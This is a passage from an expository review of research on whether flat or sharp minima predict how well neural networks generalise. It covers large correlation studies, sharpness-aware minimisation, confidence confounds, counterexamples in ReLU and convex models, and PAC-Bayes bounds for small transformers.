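In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues published the largest test of the correlation between flatness and generalisation. They trained over 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different settings, and checked how well more than 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap. They scored each measure by its Kendall rank correlation with the gap, computed among networks that differed in one setting and then averaged over the settings. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), the sharpness measures did best. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights scored only 0.360 and 0.398, which means they put about 70% of pairs of networks in the right order.

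Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected in the same year that an average can hide failures. A measure whose correlation with generalisation is 0.9 when the learning rate varies and −0.1 when the depth varies averages 0.4, even though it is useless for comparing depths. They argued for judging a measure by how well it predicts generalisation across all conditions, including those where it does worst.

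Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, extended the test to larger networks. They used 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation and dropout. Their main measure was adaptive sharpness, which limits each weight's change in proportion to its size, so rescaling layers doesn't affect the measure. They let each weight change by up to 0.2% of its value and searched for the highest loss separately on groups of 256 training images.

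The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so in some comparisons the sharper networks had lower test error. This was an easier test for sharpness to pass than the 2020 one, because it compared only networks with the same architecture and training images. Similar tests covered CLIP, which matches images to captions, and the language model BERT, both pretrained and then trained further on new tasks. In several cases, sharper networks did consistently better on data that differed from the training set.

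### What else changes with flatness

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. Higher learning rates went with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. The learning rate affects sharpness because gradient descent can't stay at a minimum where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. It also affects how far the weights move during training, which can help or harm a network regardless of where the weights end up.

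Batch size changes the noise in the gradient and the number of updates per epoch, so the large-batch and small-batch networks that Keskar and colleagues compared differed in both respects as well as in sharpness. The weight-decay experiments of Li and colleagues showed that the size of the weights also affects measured sharpness, but adaptive measures correct for this.

Adaptive measures of flatness don't correct for a classifier's confidence. Suppose a two-class classifier has a single weight w and logit wx. If w = 1 and x = 2.2, it gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9. Tripling w raises this to 0.9986 but doesn't change which class it chooses for any input, so it makes the same mistakes. The Fisher information about w, multiplied by w² as an adaptive measure would do, still falls from about 0.43 to 0.06, which makes the classifier look about seven times as flat.

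One remedy is to divide the logits on each input by their standard deviation across the classes. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) both become (2.45, 1.22, 0). Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the sharpness of the 56 transformers with and without this correction, and it did not predict test error either way. So confidence alone can't explain why the correlation disappeared on ImageNet.

### Networks that are sharper and better

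Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, controlled for several of these factors at once. They trained each network ten times with each method, using the same ten sets of initial weights, data order, learning rate and batch size across methods. The methods were weight decay, data augmentation (random rotations and crops), SAM, and some combinations of these. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher relative flatness means a sharper minimum.

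| Training method | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The sharpest network performed best and the flattest performed worst. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and for other architectures, with some exceptions. Weight decay alone made networks sharper without making them more accurate. On TinyImageNet, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43.

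Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A difficult boundary can require precise weights even if the network has memorised nothing.

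Confidence is a simpler explanation for much of the table. The plain network fitted its training images almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.0001. The augmented networks trained on altered copies and didn't fully fit the originals, so they were probably less certain about them. Both measures shrink as predictions on the training images become certain. The Fisher–Rao estimate shrinks especially fast because it uses the gradient of the training loss, which is zero at a perfect fit.

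Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained the same ResNet-18 on completely random labels, which it memorised, and measured a relative flatness of 47 on the same images. By this measure, a network that had learned nothing useful was about 60 times as flat as the augmented network that classified 88.6% of new images correctly. Matching the starting weights and training settings is not enough for a fair comparison if the networks end training with different levels of confidence.

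### Sharpness together with complexity

Cheng and colleagues looked at whether sharpness predicts generalisation better when considered alongside network complexity. For each of 12 combinations of network, dataset and optimiser, they trained at least 48 networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept only the networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per combination.

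They measured sharpness in two ways. One is the trace of the Hessian H after scaling each entry by the sizes of its two weights, which describes the effect of infinitesimal steps. The other is the average rise in loss after adding random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. Their most reliable measure of complexity was the overall size of the logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting the mean logit for each input. It depends only on the network's outputs, so no rescaling or change of coordinates that preserves those outputs affects it.

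The table shows how often each measure put two networks in the wrong order. Guessing would give 50%. The last column combines the noise measure with the size of the logits, and counts only pairs in which one network is lower on both.

| Network and data | Trace of H | Loss under large noise | Size of logits | Noise and logits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
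| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |

The trace did worse than guessing in five of the six rows. Among the vision transformers, the network with less curvature had the larger gap 85% of the time. Confidence can produce this result, because larger logits reduce the curvature at the minimum and also raise the loss on every test image that the network gets wrong. Cheng and colleagues defined the gap as test loss minus training loss, and the training loss was at most 0.01, so the gap is nearly the test loss. If the wrong one of two classes has a logit 5 units higher than the right one, the loss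 is about 5 nats, and doubling the logits raises it to about 10 without changing the accuracy.

The noise measure is the best evidence that flatness predicts generalisation. It ordered most pairs correctly in all six rows, though barely more than half in the last. PAC-Bayes bounds also contain the loss under noise rather than the curvature itself. But noise half the size of a weight moves the weights far outside the region that the Hessian or the Fisher matrix F describes, so the measure's success doesn't carry over to measures built from either matrix.

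Some of the improvement from combining two measures would occur even if their mistakes were independent. Measures that were wrong on 13.3% and 25.7% of pairs would then both be wrong on 3.4% and both right on 64.4%, which gives an error rate of 5% on the pairs where they agreed. The observed rate was 1.5%, so the two measures do complement each other. A linear formula using both accounted for 95% of the variance in the gap for this ResNet-18, against 86% for noise alone and 20% for the logits alone. But the combination makes no prediction when the measures disagree, and it failed for the Wide ResNet without batch normalisation.

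### Training towards flat minima

A quantity can be useful to penalise in training without predicting generalisation well across many networks. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weights and often improves a network, although rescaling can change that length without changing the function the network computes. The success of sharpness-aware minimisation is therefore compatible with the weak correlations between flatness and generalisation.

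*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Pierre Foret and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, which aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Its uphill step approximates that highest loss by treating the loss as linear nearby. SAM also omits the Hessian term that exact differentiation of the shifted loss would produce. Each update takes two gradient computations instead of one.

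The two-weight network f(x) = abx with target x shows how SAM can lead to flatter minima. Its nonzero eigenvalue on the curve ab = 1 is a² + b², which is smallest when a and b are equal. At a = 2 and b = 0.51, an ordinary gradient step with a step size of 0.1 lowers the imbalance a² − b² by about 0.00002, while a SAM step with ρ = 0.05 lowers it by about 0.003. SAM's reduction is about the same at b = 0.49, on the other side of the curve. As long as the weights keep moving around the minimum, SAM steadily shifts them towards the flattest one.

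SAM's gains are consistent, though usually modest. In the comparison by Jang and colleagues, it beat SGD on every image classifier, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA fine-tunes a large model by freezing its weight matrices and training a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices B and A. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the correction unchanged, so Deng and colleagues looked for the change to the full matrix that raises the loss most, then converted it into a change to B. On a set of language tasks, their method beat ordinary LoRA by 1.0% on average and fine-tuning of all the weights by 0.5%. They treat these gains as evidence that generalisation depends on sharpness, but better accuracy alone can't show why the method works.

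Mason-Williams and colleagues varied SAM's ρ and found that larger values generally led to sharper networks by their invariant measures. With ρ = 0.25, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.5% and relative flatness (higher means sharper) was 4,876, compared with 72.0% and 35 without SAM. With ρ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 62.9%. Only the smallest value, 0.0025, gave networks that were both flatter and slightly more accurate than those trained without SAM, at 73.3%. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the loss robust in a few important directions while leaving it sharp by broader measures. SAM may also stop networks from becoming very confident, which would raise these measures for the reason given above.

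### What an experiment must hold fixed

A network's results on new data depend only on the function it computes. Rescaling two layers changes many sharpness measures without changing that function. Flatness can therefore affect generalisation only through a change in the function, and an experiment has to show that flatness was what mattered about that change.

Testing whether flatness itself improves generalisation requires training every network with the same initial weights, data order, learning rate, batch size and number of updates. The networks must also be compared at the same training loss, with a correction for the size of the logits and a measure of flatness that ignores rescaling. Experiments with matched starting weights meet the training conditions, but sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) still changes both the final loss and the model's confidence. A useful control would move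 the weights by the same distance ρ as SAM, but in a random direction, before computing the gradient. If this improved accuracy as much as SAM does, the search for the steepest direction would not be the cause.

### Training away from flat minima

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse intervention in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They began with grokking, in which a network generalises only long after memorising its training set. They trained a small transformer for a million steps on half of the possible problems in a modular arithmetic task. Relative flatness, a measure on which higher values mean sharper, stayed high while the network memorised and fell steeply around the time it began to generalise.

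They compared this with neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's activations for each class gather around a single point. Neural collapse began earlier, during memorisation. Adding a penalty that prevented it in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 didn't change accuracy, so they concluded that generalisation doesn't require neural collapse.

Han and colleagues next changed the training loss to reward sharpness by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima. With this reward throughout training, a ResNet-10 reached about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 78% at best. A vision transformer reached about 38% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with about 43% at best. When they removed the reward partway through, accuracy recovered and relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9 in the ResNet and from 22,213 to 313 in the transformer. They conclude that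 flatness is necessary for generalisation.

Han and colleagues' experiments show only that rewarding sharpness in this way harms a network. Relative flatness, for which higher values mean a sharper minimum, falls as predictions become certain, so the reward works against the cross-entropy loss, as they acknowledge. The networks may therefore have generalised worse because they fitted the data worse. After removing the reward, they also added standard regularisation, which contributed to the recovery. They rewarded an upper bound on relative flatness rather than the exact value, so training could have increased the reward partly through changes that do not affect the predictions, such as the shifts of the last layer's rows that Opazo described.

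The augmented networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues had high accuracy and very sharp minima by the same kind of measure, which directly challenges the claim that flatness is necessary for generalisation. A defender could answer that relative flatness should predict generalisation only when the training features represent the whole data distribution, and that networks with different levels of confidence aren't comparable. Han and colleagues also report that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation. They suggest that SGD already finds minima that are flat enough, so discouraging flatness does harm but encouraging it adds little.

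### When the flattest networks fail

Whether flatness guarantees generalisation depends on the details of the network. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Every input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They studied four kinds of two-layer ReLU network, measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, and trained the networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), one example at a time.

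| Network | Every flattest solution generalises | SAM finds a solution that generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | yes | yes |
| With biases in the first layer | no | no |
| With a simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| With a simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

Without biases, the error of a flattest solution shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of training examples. The proof shows that a flattest solution must have a small sum, over the hidden units, of the length of each unit's incoming weight vector times the size of its outgoing weight. Rescaling a unit doesn't change this product. Flatness helps here because it limits the size of the function the network can compute.

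Adding biases allows a network to memorise its training data without becoming sharper. With d = 30, a hidden unit can have weights equal to one training input and a bias of −29. On that input the weighted sum is 30, so the unit outputs 1. On any other input of this kind the sum is at most 28, so the unit outputs 0. With one such unit for each training example, a network can store all the correct answers. Wen and colleagues proved that some network of this type is among the flattest of all solutions. With 100 training examples, that network is wrong on all of the roughly one billion other inputs.

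With layer normalisation, some of the flattest solutions memorise and others generalise, but SAM found one that generalises. Minimising sharpness can't explain this, since both kinds are equally flat. Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM must also rely on some other mechanism, which they don't identify.

### A convex example

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that these failures can occur even without the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks, when the loss is smooth and convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. The paper requires an unusually strong form of flatness, in which the loss is exactly zero throughout a ball of radius ρ around the solution.

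In their construction, each of the n training examples z is a list of 2ⁿ random bits. The model has one weight wᵢ for each bit and one extra weight u. The loss on an example is

½ max(0, √(u² + Σ zᵢwᵢ²) − ρ)²

A weight wᵢ affects the loss only when its bit is 1. The chance that a particular bit is 0 in all n training examples is 1/2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ bits, so the chance that at least one of them is 0 in every example is about 63%. The training data contain no information about the weight of such a bit. The table compares three solutions for ρ = 0.1, where "unseen weight" refers to the weight of such a bit.

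| Solution | Highest training loss within a distance of 0.1 | Average loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen weight = 1, all others 0 | 0 | 0.2025 |
| u = 0.1, all others 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| All weights 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solution in the first row is perfectly flat but generalises badly. Half of all new examples have a 1 in the unseen position, and its loss on each of those is ½ × 0.9² = 0.405. The solution in the second row is sharp because it lies on the edge of the flat region, yet it is correct on every possible example.

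The Hessian of the training loss is zero at both flat solutions, and it stays zero under any reparameterisation because the gradient is also zero there. So no measure of curvature at the minimum can distinguish the flat solution that generalises from the one that doesn't.

Schliserman and colleagues also found that gradient descent on the highest loss within a given radius reaches a flat minimum, but the loss on new data can remain large when that radius exceeds ρ. SAM can generalise equally badly when the loss has no flat region, and in another example it settles at a sharp minimum although a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalise as well as possible in the same setting.

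The results refute the claim that flat solutions always generalise, but they are weak evidence about typical networks. The construction needs exponentially many weights, about 10³⁰ for 100 training examples, and whether the training methods fail depends on particular step sizes and radii. The problem also always has a flat solution that generalises. It is still unknown whether there are problems in which every flat solution fails to generalise.

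### Adding the size of the weights

In the convex example, the bad flat solution is at a distance of 1 from the origin and the good one is at the origin. PAC-Bayes bounds use both flatness and distance from the origin, since a solution needs a low loss under noise and a short code relative to a fixed distribution P. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives such a bound for small transformers that learn functions of T bits. Each function is a sum of ω terms, and each term depends on whether the number of ones among D chosen bits is even.

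A transformer designed by hand can compute such a function exactly, and the trace of its Hessian provably grows no faster than ωD³. The generalisation bound has two main terms. With noise of standard deviation σ on every weight and m training examples, the sharpness term grows as σ² because noise spoils the predictions, and the term for the size of the weights shrinks as 1/(σ√m) because noisier weights take less information to describe. If we ignore the smaller terms, the best σ gives a bound proportional to m^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples.

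The bound applies to a trained network only if its weights are no larger and its minimum no sharper than those of the hand-built transformer. Minimising a weighted sum of the two quantities doesn't ensure this, because training could reduce one while increasing the other. Lintilhac and Shaikh therefore checked the condition for 11 random functions at each level of complexity. Both quantities were about 100 times smaller in the trained networks. As the bound predicts, the measured generalisation gap grew with D, and grew faster when ω was larger.

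For functions with T = 20, D = 2 and ω = 10, the bound becomes useful at 8,192 training examples if one term is replaced with a value measured on the hand-built transformer. The version proved entirely by analysis needs about 2 billion examples, or about 2,000 for each of the roughly one million possible 20-bit inputs.

Lintilhac and Shaikh suggest that combining sharpness with the size of the weights makes the measure less sensitive to rescaling, because a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. This doesn't hold for the two-weight network. On the curve ab = 1, the trace of the Hessian and the squared length of the weights both equal a² + b², so rescaling away from equal weights increases both and makes the bound worse. Rouchouse and colleagues remove the dependence on rescaling by searching over rescaled copies.
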